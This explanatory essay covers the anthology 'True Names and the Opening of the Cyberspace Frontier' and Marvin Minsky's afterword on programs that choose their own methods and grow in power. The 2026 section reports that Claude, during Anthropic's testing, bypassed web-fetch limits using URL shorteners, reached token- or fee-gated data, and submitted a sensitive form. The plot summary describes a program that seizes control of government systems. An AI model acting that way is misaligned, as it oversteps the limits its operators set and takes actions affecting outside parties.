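# "True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier" (2001) and Marvin Minsky's afterword

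## The novella, Minsky's 1984 afterword and the 2001 book

*True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier* is an anthology edited by James Frenkel and published by Tor Books in December 2001. Its centrepiece is Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), about computer hackers who meet in a shared virtual world and hide their legal identities from the government and from each other. The anthology also includes essays by computer scientists, privacy activists and designers of online worlds. It ends with an afterword that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1984 for an earlier edition of the novella.

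Vinge (1944–2024) held a doctorate in mathematics and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. Many people who have never read his fiction know him for the Singularity, his name for the point when greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, the paper that made the idea influential dates from 1993, twelve years after *True Names*. In *The Man Who Finally Won the Hugo*, a profile for a 1995 convention, Frenkel recalls that Vinge had given up fiction by 1976 to concentrate on academic work. His return to writing, which led to the novella, came after his then wife, the novelist Joan D. Vinge, won a large advance in 1978. Frenkel reports that Vinge considered his late start in the formal study of computers something of an advantage, because he did not know what was "impossible".

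### The story

The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, quotes Vinge's account of how a chat gave him the idea for the novella. He had logged in to a computer anonymously when a stranger, also anonymous, started a typed conversation with him through a program called TALK. Each tried to work out the other's true name. Vinge gave up and excused himself by claiming to be a personality simulator whose artificial nature would become obvious if it kept talking. Afterwards he realised that he had been living a science fiction story. He wrote the novella between June 1979 and January 1980, and included both hidden names and a program that passes for a person.

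Vinge's hero is Roger Pollack, who writes interactive novels in the forests of Northern California. On the network he is Mr. Slippery, a "warlock" in a group of expert hackers called the Coven. They meet in the Other Plane, a shared virtual world whose magical scenery stands for real networks and programs. To enter it, Pollack fixes five electrodes to his scalp. The link carries only about fifty thousand baud, far less than a flat video picture needs, and his imagination builds the rest from sparse cues, much as a reader imagines a scene from a few words. The path to the Coven, for instance, looks like a row of stepping stones through a swamp. Each stone is a hop from one information network to the next, and a traveller who picks the wrong one drops back into the ordinary world.

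A warlock's true name is the legal identity behind the persona, and whoever learns it gains power over the warlock. When the story starts, federal agents have learned Pollack's. They reasoned that some artists and novelists must also be hackers, and found him by watching the good ones. They could jail him or take away his licence to operate a computer, in a society where 98 percent of jobs involve one. Instead they want him to spy on the Coven, because they are frightened of somebody else.

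In the novella, the government has spent thirty years replacing written rules with programs that allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy. The Mailman, who never converses in real time and often takes a day or two to answer a message, has been quietly rewriting those programs. Investigators discovered the tampering only because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper. They then checked the older departments, the only ones where a direct check was possible, and found that about thirty percent of the decision modules had been altered.

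Pollack hunts the Mailman with Erythrina, the ablest member of the Coven. The government lets them use its computers, and they spread their minds across the world's machines until they are far more than human. They defeat the Mailman's programs and then give up most of the power they have gained. At that point neither Pollack nor the government knows whether the Mailman was a person, or even came from Earth.

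In the last scene, Pollack goes to Rhode Island and meets the woman behind Erythrina, Debby Charteris, who is stooped and white-haired. She began her career as a keypunch operator and later worked on missile-defence software. She has had one stroke and expects another. On the Other Plane, she relies on a program that detects when her attention fails and reloads her short-term memory from a thirty-second backup.

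Charteris has traced the Mailman to a National Security Agency (NSA) team that was trying, about ten years earlier, to automate the protection of computer systems. The team wrote a kernel, a small starting program meant to live inside large systems and grow in power and awareness whatever policies or mistakes its operators made. Managers cancelled the project because they saw a resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own positions. Charteris guesses that a careless researcher left a copy behind. It grew slowly, partly by its own design and partly because the networks around it were growing. The Mailman acted without malice and did roughly what the NSA had ordered. Charteris describes it as "taking over the System, protecting it from everyone—even its owners".

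The Mailman replied slowly because the part of it that could hold a conversation needed hours of computing for every few seconds of self-awareness. Ordinary programs handled everything it had to do quickly. In several years of running, it had been aware, in the human sense, for fifteen or twenty hours.

Charteris then confesses that she kept the Mailman's kernel. While the Mailman lay in ruins, she worked out how to make the kernel accept any personality as input, and she transfers a little more of her own on each visit to the Other Plane. When her body dies, the copy will carry on, as slow as the Mailman until she designs faster processors. Pollack could still stop her, but he decides not to. He reflects that every race must pass through a few years or decades in which its freedom depends on the goodwill of one or two individuals, and he is glad this one is Ery. The ending is happy but uneasy,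 since only her character protects anybody. Minsky's afterword discusses two questions it leaves open: what happens when people build programs that grow by themselves, and whether a copy of Erythrina would be Erythrina.

### How Minsky came to write for the book

Dell published *True Names* in 1981 in *Binary Star No. 5*, a paperback that paired it with George R. R. Martin's *Nightflyers*. The format suited a story of about 30,000 words, which is too long for most anthologies and too short to fill a book. According to a contents list quoted in a 2002 mailing-list message by Ziana Astralos, each author wrote an afterword to the other's story, so Martin wrote the first afterword to *True Names*.

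Minsky noticed the story almost at once. Frenkel recalls that Minsky discussed *True Names* at length in his address to the Nebula Awards banquet, which the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) held at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York on 25 April 1981. Frenkel was Vinge's editor and so not a neutral witness, but he may well have been there, because his wife, Joan D. Vinge, was nominated for best novel that night. SFWA's *1980 Nebula Awards* lists Minsky among the speakers but doesn't give his subject. Abbate calls his speech the keynote, which seems to be a mistake, since SFWA lists Barbara Marx Hubbard as the keynote speaker.

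The timing of Minsky's talk is better evidence of his enthusiasm than the billing. The prizes that evening were for work from 1980, so *True Names* was not a candidate. Minsky, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chose to talk to a roomful of professional writers about a novella that filled half a paperback, within about four months of its publication.

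Abbate links the speech to an invitation to write an afterword for the second edition. Bluejay Books, a small publisher that Frenkel founded in 1983, released that edition. The book's note on contributors describes Minsky's essay as written "especially for this book". Bluejay dropped Martin's afterword and added illustrations by Bob Walters.

Abbate and a November 2001 Kirkus Reviews notice of the anthology date the afterword to 1983, but the evidence from the time points to 1984. Bluejay's copyright page has "Afterword copyright © 1984 by Marvin Minsky" and gives November 1984 for the first printing. Minsky also kept a shorter text online, the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, dated October 1, 1984. It opens in nearly the same words as the printed afterword but omits the sentence in which Minsky explains what he thinks *True Names* is about.

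Minsky's essay describes on-screen icons as having already reached the mainstream of computing with Apple's Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984. He may have accepted the invitation or begun a draft in 1983, when Bluejay was starting up, but he cannot have finished the printed text then. Abbate and Kirkus were both working from the 2001 reprint, where short headnotes date some of the other pieces, so a mistaken headnote is the most likely source of the wrong year.

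### The wait for the anthology

Bluejay stopped trading in 1986. The following year another publisher, Baen, included the novella in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories. The novella then became scarce. In January 1995 a reader who had heard that it was out of print asked the Cypherpunks mailing list whether anybody had a scanned copy, a request preserved in a reply by Timothy May (1995). The Cypherpunks were a network of programmers and activists, formed in 1992, who promoted cryptography to protect privacy. May, one of the founders, had first read the story in 1986 in a dog-eared photocopy and later in the Bluejay paperback. Kirkus still described the novella as hard to find in 2001.

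By then Frenkel had moved to Tor, and the anthology was his third edition of the work. SF Encyclopedia's *Frenkel, James R* places him at Dell, then Bluejay, then Tor, so he edited every American edition except Baen's.

The anthology was under way by 1996, about five years before it was published. May's contribution dates from that year, and in it he explains that he is leaving out web addresses because the essay will appear in a book with a shelf life of many years. Vinge wrote his introduction in August 1999, Frenkel's preface is dated August 2001, and Tor's first printing followed that December. The dates don't show why the book took so long. Its essays mostly give computer scientists' views of the Internet around 1996, rather than the look back over twenty years of *True Names* that a buyer in 2001 might have expected. One title still refers to the NII, the "National Information Infrastructure",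 a name for the network that was popular in the early 1990s.

The contents below follow FantLab's bibliographic record for *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier*. Any dates are those of writing or first publication.

| Page | Author | Piece | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | James Frenkel | Preface | 2001 |
| 15 | Vernor Vinge | Introduction | 1999 |
| 27 | Danny Hillis | "A Time of Transition/The Human Connection" | 1997 |
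| 33 | Timothy C. May | "True Nyms and Crypto Anarchy" | 1996 |
| 87 | John M. Ford | "Eventful History: Version 1.x" | |
| 99 | Alan Wexelblat | "How Is the NII Like a Prison?" | |
| 125 | Pattie Maes | "Intelligent Software" | |
| 133 | Richard M. Stallman | "The Right to Read" (a short story) | |
| 143 | Leonard N. Foner | "Cryptography and the Politics of One's True Name" | 1995 |
| 171 | Chip Morningstar and F. Randall Farmer | "The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat" | |
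| 205 | F. Randall Farmer | "Habitat: Reports from an Online Community" | |
| 213 | F. Randall Farmer | "Habitat Anecdotes" | |
| 221 | Mark Pesce | "True Magic" | 1999 |
| 239 | Vernor Vinge | *True Names* | 1981 |
| 331 | Marvin Minsky | Afterword | 1984 |

The novella starts two thirds of the way through the 2001 book. This puzzled the reviewer in SFCrowsnest's *True Names And The Opening Of The Cyberscience Frontier*, because several of the essays assume that readers have read the novella. The placement was deliberate, and Vinge defends it in the book. According to Author Wars' bibliographic entry *True Names*, Frenkel made only typographical changes to the 1984 text of the novella and Minsky's afterword.

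Reviewers disagree on how many essays the book contains. Author Wars counts nine new pieces by other writers, Kirkus counts ten articles and essays, and Publishers Weekly counts eleven. Most of the disagreement comes from three pieces about Habitat, an early online world that Morningstar and Farmer built for Lucasfilm. The three follow one another and look like a single chapter. Counting them as one gives a total of nine, or ten with Minsky's afterword, while counting them separately gives eleven without it.

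Kentaro Fukuchi (2019), reviewing the anthology for a Japanese computing magazine, names the security expert Bruce Schneier among its contributors, but FantLab's record lists no essay by him. Barnes & Noble's sales page for the first e-book edition, published in April 2015, advertises an article by Schneier and a new preface by Frenkel as additions. Fukuchi's review also lists the book at 384 pages, which is the length of the e-book, while the paperback has 352.

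Fukuchi reports that Stallman, who founded the free software movement, withdrew "The Right to Read" from the e-book in protest at the restrictions that e-books place on their readers, and that a statement of his reasons replaced it. The story is about a future in which lending a book is a crime. Barnes & Noble, however, sells this e-book without copy protection, at the publisher's request.

Penguin published a British paperback in 2016 with a new introduction by the novelist Hari Kunzru, which is four paragraphs long according to Author Wars' *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier*. The paperback kept Vinge's introduction, which still treats August 1999 as the present.

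## Minsky on telling programs what we want, and the risks

Minsky begins his afterword by observing that people drive a car without knowing how the engine works, ride in one without knowing how the driver works, and drive themselves to work without knowing how they work themselves. He then says that Vinge's novella is about "how we cope with things we don't understand", in a sentence missing from the short version. That is an odd theme to pick out of a story about hackers and a rogue program, but the first half of the essay builds on it, from the account of computer icons to the warnings that writers on AI risk later quoted.

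Minsky argues that people cope by analogy. When a thing's inner workings are too strange or complicated to deal with, they pick out the parts of its behaviour they can follow and attach familiar names or symbols to them.

### The door and the icon

Minsky takes his example from the doors of the Coven's castle. He imagines an architect who invents a way of getting from one place to another so unlike anything in human experience that nobody who saw it would guess its purpose. The architect only has to give it a rectangular outline, a knob at waist height, or a push-plate with "EXIT" in red and white, and every visitor from Earth will know what it is for and how to work it.

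Minsky admits that this looks like trickery, because the device has no hinges and no slab of wood. He replies that every name or symbol is only a partial truth, which works by leaving out the details that matter least for the purpose at hand. Someone who wants to be in the next room needs to know only that the device will get them there. On the Other Plane even the journey can be left out, because nobody's body moves and programs only change what the warlocks perceive. The physical location of the machines that hold the warlocks' minds matters only in the final battle, when the warlocks have to defend those machines and fall back on ordinary military maps.

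An icon on a screen does the same job as the architect's knob. It shows a way to use a program, and Minsky denies that it should also show how the program works. Because a use is an idea in the user's mind, the icon has to draw on symbols the user already has. That is why Pollack sees his watcher program as a frog. Minsky thinks designers of early computer games understood this first. Alan Kay's group at Xerox developed the idea for personal computers in the 1970s.

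Minsky writes that some researchers had also tried to make icons for programmers, which would show how a program works so that people could build new programs out of old ones. These did less well, perhaps because they included too much low-level detail. Minsky wasn't troubled, since he expected programming itself to change and believed that Vinge expected this too.

Programming languages describe processes step by step, and Minsky thought such descriptions meticulous but "conceptually impoverished". He predicted that people would instead express what they wanted done through words, gestures or examples, and an "intention-understanding" program would write the code. Experts' knowledge of the lower levels of programming would be built into these programs once and for all, so everyone else could think just about their wants and needs. His reason was that no user really cares how a program works,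 only what it does.

Users don't care how a program works as long as it works. They may care a great deal once it fails or does something slightly different from what they had in mind, and someone who sees only the program's effects may notice the bad ones late. Minsky knew this and turned directly from his forecast to its dangers.

### Three risks

People writing a program or an essay often think they know what they want and just can't express it clearly enough. Minsky begins with this belief, which he considers a comforting self-deception. It assumes that the mind has a simple self at its center with pure, unmixed wishes, and that the only problem is conveying those wishes from this inner self to the outer one. He calls this picture pre-Freudian and suggests that people keep it because it excuses their ambivalence.

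If Minsky is right, no improvement in the interface will be enough. For example, a man might ask for a program that keeps his inbox quiet and makes sure he never misses anything. Even if the program interpreted every word correctly, it could still have no single intention to carry out, because he has two and has never chosen between them.

Minsky also thinks it is always dangerous to leave a servant much choice of method, whether or not the servant is a program. The wider the choice, the more can go wrong, and the master may learn too late that the servant misread the goal, perhaps on purpose. Minsky cites three old stories. In Faust, the servant is malicious. The Sorcerer's Apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for two hundred pounds and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death at work.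 His wish was modest and clear, but he didn't say where the money should come from, and it would never have occurred to him to rule out his son's death.

This risk comes with the benefit Minsky was looking forward to. Programming languages are tedious, but they require people to spell out how a task should be done, which leaves the machine little to choose. A program that understands intentions is useful because it chooses how to carry them out.

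Minsky sees the "ultimate risk" in people designing goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". People will be tempted to build them to gain power and to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. If a genie offered you three wishes, Minsky asks, wouldn't you first ask it to tell you what you want most? The joke returns to the problem of self-deception, since people with muddled wishes will be glad to let a machine sort them out, and will then have no settled wish of their own to check the machine against. He warns that with machines this powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to place their goals ahead of ours.

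Minsky then turns to four machines from science fiction, which act for different reasons. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* are ordered to guard people from harm and end up running every part of human life. They are Minsky's example of machines that protect us from ourselves. His example of protection from an unsuspected enemy is Colossus, the American defence computer that takes control of the world in D. F. Jones's novel. HAL, the spaceship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, concludes that human beings are inadequate to the mission they themselves proposed. The Mailman, the last example, has no such justification and acts only on motives of its own.

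Minsky asserts this danger more than he argues for it. He doesn't explain why a small design error would make a machine put itself first, when most design errors produce a machine that doesn't work. His examples don't help much either. Williamson's robots, Colossus and HAL all still pursue some version of a purpose that people gave them, so they look a lot like the servant who misreads an order, with the added problem that nobody can take the order back once a machine has the power to grow.

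In the short version, Minsky puts the unreliable servant first and self-deception second. This order has an advantage, since self-deception then leads directly into the joke about the genie. He is also more suspicious of the machines there. The "well-meaning" purpose of Williamson's robots becomes "allegedly benevolent", and Colossus acts only "seemingly" on our behalf. He is more cautious about the end of programming, which will come "eventually", whereas in the book people will "not much longer" build large systems in the old way. The online text contains some paragraphs twice, with one of each pair almost identical to the book, so it looks like a file in the middle of revision, and it is hard to say which order he finally preferred.

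### The Mailman's motives

Minsky's account of the Mailman doesn't fit the story very well. In the afterword, he says it acts "simply because the new machine has motives of its very own". But in the last scene, Charteris tells Pollack that it was "only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect computer systems, and it protected them even from their owners. She suspects that it would eventually have used nuclear blackmail to bring the rest of the world into line. The Mailman is closer to "The Monkey's Paw", because it carried out its orders faithfully but by means that nobody would have approved.

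Minsky's view is closer to what the police believe at the start. One of the officers who come for Pollack thinks the Mailman is ideologically motivated and "wants control". But the police are frightened and are looking for a human being.

Minsky's view has some support. Charteris pieced her account together from the Mailman's wreckage and the original project's records, and she is not a neutral witness, since she has secretly kept the kernel. The Mailman was also self-aware, though only for some hours in total, and it might have formed wishes that its designers never gave it. One could even argue that a program built to disregard its operators' policies puts its goals ahead of theirs by design. Still, Vinge ends the story with Charteris's explanation.

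The Mailman matches Minsky's ultimate risk in being a program that grows, but the accident is different. Minsky blames careless design, whereas Charteris suspects that someone carelessly left a copy behind.

### Later readers

Writers on AI risk took up the afterword about thirty years later, and mostly used pieces of it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of an AI risk research institute and posting as lukeprog (2012), published a timeline of novel ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Minsky has no entry of his own, but Muehlhauser puts him in a "see also" list under *With Folded Hands*, which he credits with the idea that human values are complex and fragile, so that a machine can follow a rule to the letter with results nobody wanted. He credits the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1959 described a machine that designs a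 better machine, and added that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. *True Names* has no entry either. For a program that spreads through computer networks and gathers resources, Muehlhauser cites Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*.

This seems fair as a judgment about who came first. Minsky drew on earlier fiction and named his sources. His own contribution is the distinction between the three risks and the joke that connects them, neither of which fits well in a timeline of firsts.

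Muehlhauser later discussed Minsky at greater length in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*. He quotes the passage on the ultimate risk but leaves out the other two risks, and he ends the list of examples at *Colossus*, omitting the Mailman. He also includes a recollection by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. According to Drexler, Minsky remarked around 1990 that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers.

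The chess machine example adds a step that the afterword lacks. The machine has no motives of its own and no defect in the ordinary sense, but more computing power would always help it achieve its goal a little better. Drexler wrote this account about twenty-five years after the conversation, when the argument had become standard, so the wording may not be exact.

Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, draw on a different part of the essay. They credit Minsky with the worry that AI may not do what we want because we have difficulty expressing our true desires. They connect this with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The connection is reasonable, but the paraphrase nearly reverses Minsky's point, which was that we don't have true desires that we merely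 struggle to express. In *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, a 2024 University of Houston radio essay, Krešo Josić treats these as separate problems, saying that we rarely know exactly what we want and are also bad at putting it into words.

### How worried was Minsky?

Minsky probably gave the risks less weight than these readers suggest. They take up three paragraphs of a long essay, and he proposes no safeguard or delay. He then turns to whether Erythrina's copy would be Erythrina and to the workings of the mind, and ends with advice on where AI research should go next.

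Ten years later, Minsky wrote about the same future for *Scientific American*, in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). His answer was "Yes, but they will be our children." He argued that people will replace worn-out body parts, then add to their brains, and eventually replace their brains too. Because people would turn themselves into machines this way, he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". His 1984 warning depends on that distinction, because machines can put their goals ahead of ours only if they are separate from us.

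In the 1994 essay, Minsky does advise care with anything that can reproduce itself, including people, and he asks who should decide what our "mind-children" are like. He still thinks that people are terrible at important decisions and leave to chance whatever they are unsure about. But the kind of large-scale mind or culture he warns against is one that gets locked into a form and stops growing, whereas in the afterword he saw growth as the danger.

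Minsky may have changed his mind, although the remark about chess came between the two essays, if Drexler has the date right. More likely, he found the danger real and interesting but never thought it a reason to hold back.

### The forecasts in 2026

Around 2010, Abbate observed that the general public didn't seem worried either. Scams, identity theft and children's safety online were much more prominent fears in American popular culture than an attack by self-aware software. Of all the technology in the novella, she thought only self-aware programs with desires of their own were "nowhere near achievement". Her description of 2010 is hard to fault, but she was looking for a program like the Mailman, and none of Minsky's three risks requires a program to be self-aware.

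Four decades later, Minsky's forecast about programming has largely come true. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. People also ask for code differently, as Minsky expected. Engineers at Anthropic can give the company's AI model, Claude, a loosely specified problem. Favaro and Clark (2026) write in *When AI builds itself* that "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". Minsky was too hopeful on one point, because Google's engineers still have to approve the code and so still need to understand some of its details.

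Leaving the method to the machine has had the consequences Minsky described, so far on a small scale. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took during testing and everyday work. When Claude ran into limits on its web-fetching tool, it used URL-shortening services to get around them. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

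Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in these cases and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. Even so, people had set a goal without restricting the means, and they learned afterwards which means they should have excluded. Anthropic responded by reducing the choice of means. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

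Programs that improve themselves are further off, though perhaps not by much. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, describe a test of whether AI models can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique trains a model to teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Programs that get better by learning, which Minsky had to imagine, are now ordinary, and the test was whether they could also come up with better ways to learn. Owen and Bye sum up the result as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

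That was in October. Six weeks later, the evaluation group METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". A 15 percent score may soon be out of date, and the next one may be harder to obtain.

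## Minsky on the mind as a user of machines it does not understand

After discussing the risks, Minsky takes up what he calls the novella's "last and finally dangerous question", which is whether anyone could build a second, larger self inside a machine. In the closing scene, Charteris says that the kernel is growing into "a true Erythrina, who is also truly me". Minsky asks whether such a copy would be a genuine extension of the person or only a new "person-thing" that happens to have a similar structure. He imagines a sequel in which Erythrina and Pollack are two tremendous beings in love inside the network, and wonders what they would have in common with the people they came from.

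Minsky then asks what real selves are like, since fictional characters have no inner workings to examine. This question takes up most of the remaining essay. The short version ends with the risks and omits this discussion. His answer, which he calls "the cream of the jest", is that the part of the mind we call the self controls the rest much as Vinge's warlocks control their computers. The self uses symbols for machinery that it doesn't understand.

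### Walking and thinking

Minsky suggests that readers watch themselves closely as they turn a corner on foot. He writes that you will notice you tip over slightly before you turn. You start to fall towards the inside, catch yourself on the next step, and end up moving in a new direction. If you only took a longer step on one side, the way a rower turns a boat by pulling harder on one oar, you would topple towards the outside of the turn. You just think something like "Go that way!", but turning takes hundreds of muscles, bones and joints, and in 1984 the scientists who studied locomotion barely understood how the body coordinates them.

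Minsky believes that people use their own minds as they use machines, without understanding how they work. Someone who has solved a hard problem can rarely say where the answer came from, beyond "I just got this idea" or "It occurred to me". People often told him they were certain that no computer could ever be self-aware, and he would ask why they were so sure that they were self-aware themselves. He reports that their reply amounted to "I'm aware hence I'm aware." He grants that some people judge their own motives well, but he doubts that they do it by looking inward. They may figure themselves out the same way they figure out other people.

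Minsky describes consciousness as the part of the mind that specialises in using the other parts, rather than in looking inward. Minds evolved to meet needs, so they represent things by their uses, and people can hardly see a hammer except as something to hammer with. Consciousness treats the rest of the mind the same way. Minsky compares it to someone at a terminal who picks names from menus while other systems do the work. It attends to details only when something goes wrong. A person with an injured leg, for example, may begin for the first time to form theories about how to turn left. Minsky even sees value in confusion, because people who can say that they are confused have noticed something about how their own minds are working.

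This is why he calls the novella "a realistic portrait of our own, real-life predicament", although Vinge tells it as a fantasy.

Minsky also denies that a better view of the inside would help. Scientists had spent years looking at fragments of the brain's wiring through microscopes without arriving at a general theory of what it does. He thinks meditation makes matters worse because it asks people to suspend the habits of thought they use to interpret complicated things. He also discusses biofeedback devices, which let patients see or hear the signals in their own nerves. These can help someone learn to use an injured limb faster, but the patient learns to control the signal without learning how the circuit works. What scientists knew about walking came from three centuries of mechanics and a century of control engineering.

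### A society without a common language

A user at a terminal sounds like a small person inside the head, whose own thinking would then need explaining. Minsky himself calls this inner person an "unproductive and paradoxical idea" in the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* (1986). He avoids the problem by saying that the user, too, consists of parts, each too simple to have a mind of its own.

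He had been working on this theory for more than a decade. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces it to discussions in the early 1970s between Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert. The two had built a robot that looked at structures made of children's blocks and copied them, and had found that no single method worked well enough. For example, the robot could rarely make out a shape by vision alone and also needed to know what sorts of object it was likely to see. They drafted much of a book together in the mid-1970s but abandoned it because the ideas weren't ready, and Minsky continued the work alone.

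In the afterword, Minsky suspects that the skull contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, accumulated over four hundred million years of evolution. As evidence, he points out that people use one part of the brain to hear words, others to hear musical pitch or natural sounds, and another for faces. In a later interview, he put the number at "100 or 200 or heaven knows how many". He supposes that these computers form a rough hierarchy, like the divisions of a company, with narrow skills at the bottom and long-range plans at the top. Each represents things in its own way, with no common code.

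Minsky argues that the parts of a mind can therefore use one another but can't explain themselves to one another. Human languages are difficult to translate because words have so many meanings, which the translator has to narrow down, while the tiny languages inside a mind are difficult to translate because they have too few. For example, a thermostat can signal only that a room is cold, and a doorbell only that someone has pressed the button. No translator could turn one signal into the other, because neither device has anything that corresponds to what the other does.

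In *Internal Communication*, a section of the 1986 book, Minsky describes a part of the block-building program named Add, which switches on two others, Get and Put. Get and Put don't need to know what the signal means, since each can do only one thing. People communicate better with each other because they share a great deal of common sense. Minsky thinks an explanation usually just points to things the listener already knows.

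The argument is convincing for parts as small as Get and Put, but less so for large ones. A system that can recognise thousands of faces has many states, so by Minsky's own reasoning its language should be rich, and he says a translator always has some hope with a rich language. For the larger parts, he has to argue instead that the upper levels deal with goals and the lower levels with processes. That would make translation difficult, but he doesn't show it would be impossible.

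Minsky tells his readers that he is compressing arguments from the forthcoming book. Some of these were older. In the abstract of *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky (1977) had already given his subject as how the simplicity of the parts affects communication within a single mind. The book also borrowed from the afterword, which Minsky credits in the glossary as the source of a section on consciousness. He is blunter in the glossary, where he uses "consciousness" mainly for the "myth" that people perceive what happens inside their own minds and adds that any attempt to inspect a short-term memory distorts it.

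### Three objections

Near the end of the afterword, Minsky says that everyone has already experienced being simulated by a computer, and he gives an imaginary reader three chances to object.

Minsky anticipates the reader's objection, "I certainly don't feel like a machine!" He replies that anyone who isn't a machine has no authority on how it feels to be one.

The reader answers that a machine could at least know that it was one. Minsky says this amounts to claiming "I think, therefore I know how thinking works", which he considers as absurd as claiming to understand engines because you can drive.

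Finally, the reader points out that a brain has many billions of cells, each linked to thousands or millions of others, and that nobody could build anything so large. Minsky has some sympathy, because for centuries the word "machine" has meant pulleys, locomotives and typewriters, and he agrees that comparing a person to one of those is an insult. He calls such words "false names" for machines that could think. He answers the objection about size by pointing to the falling price of computer memory. In 1950 no computer could store a million bits. By 1960 a million bits cost a million dollars, and by 1984 they cost a hundred.

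The price of memory fell ten-thousandfold between 1960 and 1984, halving about every 22 months. Enough memory for a brain was still too expensive. Ten billion cells with a thousand links each, at one bit per link, would need ten trillion bits, which would have cost a billion dollars at Minsky's 1984 price. The same memory would have cost ten trillion dollars in 1960, and it now fits on a portable drive. Minsky was right to trust the trend, but cheap memory answers only part of the reader's objection, which was also that each cell is complicated in itself.

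His other two replies prove less than he wants. If people can't see how their minds work, then not feeling like a machine isn't evidence either way about whether they are machines. Someone whose mind ran on something other than machinery, and who couldn't see how it worked either, would say the same things. Evidence that people are machines has to come from studying brains and building machines that think. Minsky seems to accept this in *Are People Machines?*, where he reworks the exchange for the 1986 book and then admits that "rhetoric won't settle anything".

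Minsky also takes self-awareness to mean knowing what is going on in one's mind. Many people who say they are aware mean that they have experiences at all, and they doubt that a machine would have any. You can be sure that a toothache hurts without knowing how your brain produces the pain. Minsky does not address the doubt about machine experience in the afterword.

### Do people know how they think?

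Minsky cites no experiments on how well people know their own thinking, but the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had reviewed dozens of studies and added several of their own in *Telling More Than We Can Know*.

An older experiment, which Norman Maier published in 1931, comes very close to Minsky's examples. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them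 credited the useless hint.

In their own best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Another experiment bears directly on Minsky's suggestion that people figure themselves out from the outside. Participants judged a person's likeability, intelligence and other qualities, then reported how much various facts had swayed them. Observers who had only a general description of the facts guessed how much each had mattered. The two groups' answers matched closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about intelligence and about equally wrong about the other qualities, so any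 private view the participants had of their own reasoning gave them no advantage over the observers.

Nisbett and Wilson were more careful than Minsky about what this meant. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that their studies couldn't show that people are never right. They also accepted that people know a lot about the contents of their minds, such as their feelings and plans, and denied only that people can observe the processes behind them.

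Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy*, objects that the stocking study asks about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection would be of the decision process itself. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then say how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer the process from the choices. The accuracy of people's accounts varied a good deal, but it was often high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

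Minsky could accept that result. Someone who knows that she put rent ahead of location knows how she used her mind, which is the kind of knowledge he assigns to consciousness. She still doesn't know how her brain weighed the two. But the result counts against his more sweeping remark that "we also think without thinking".

### Would the copy be Erythrina?

When Minsky returns to the simulated life, he says it could be "very much the same" as an ordinary one, because people already exist as processes inside machines. He addresses what the copy's life would be like but never says whether the copy would be Erythrina.

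Minsky gives an answer of sorts in *Individual Identities*, another section of the 1986 book. He imagines borrowing your boat, secretly replacing every board and returning it. Whether it is still your boat depends on what you mean by "same", which he regards as a matter of degree. He then imagines someone replacing each of your brain cells with a chip that does the same job. The new machine would think as you do and insist that it was you, and whether it was right is "merely a matter of words". On this view, a mind's identity lies in how each of its states leads to the next.

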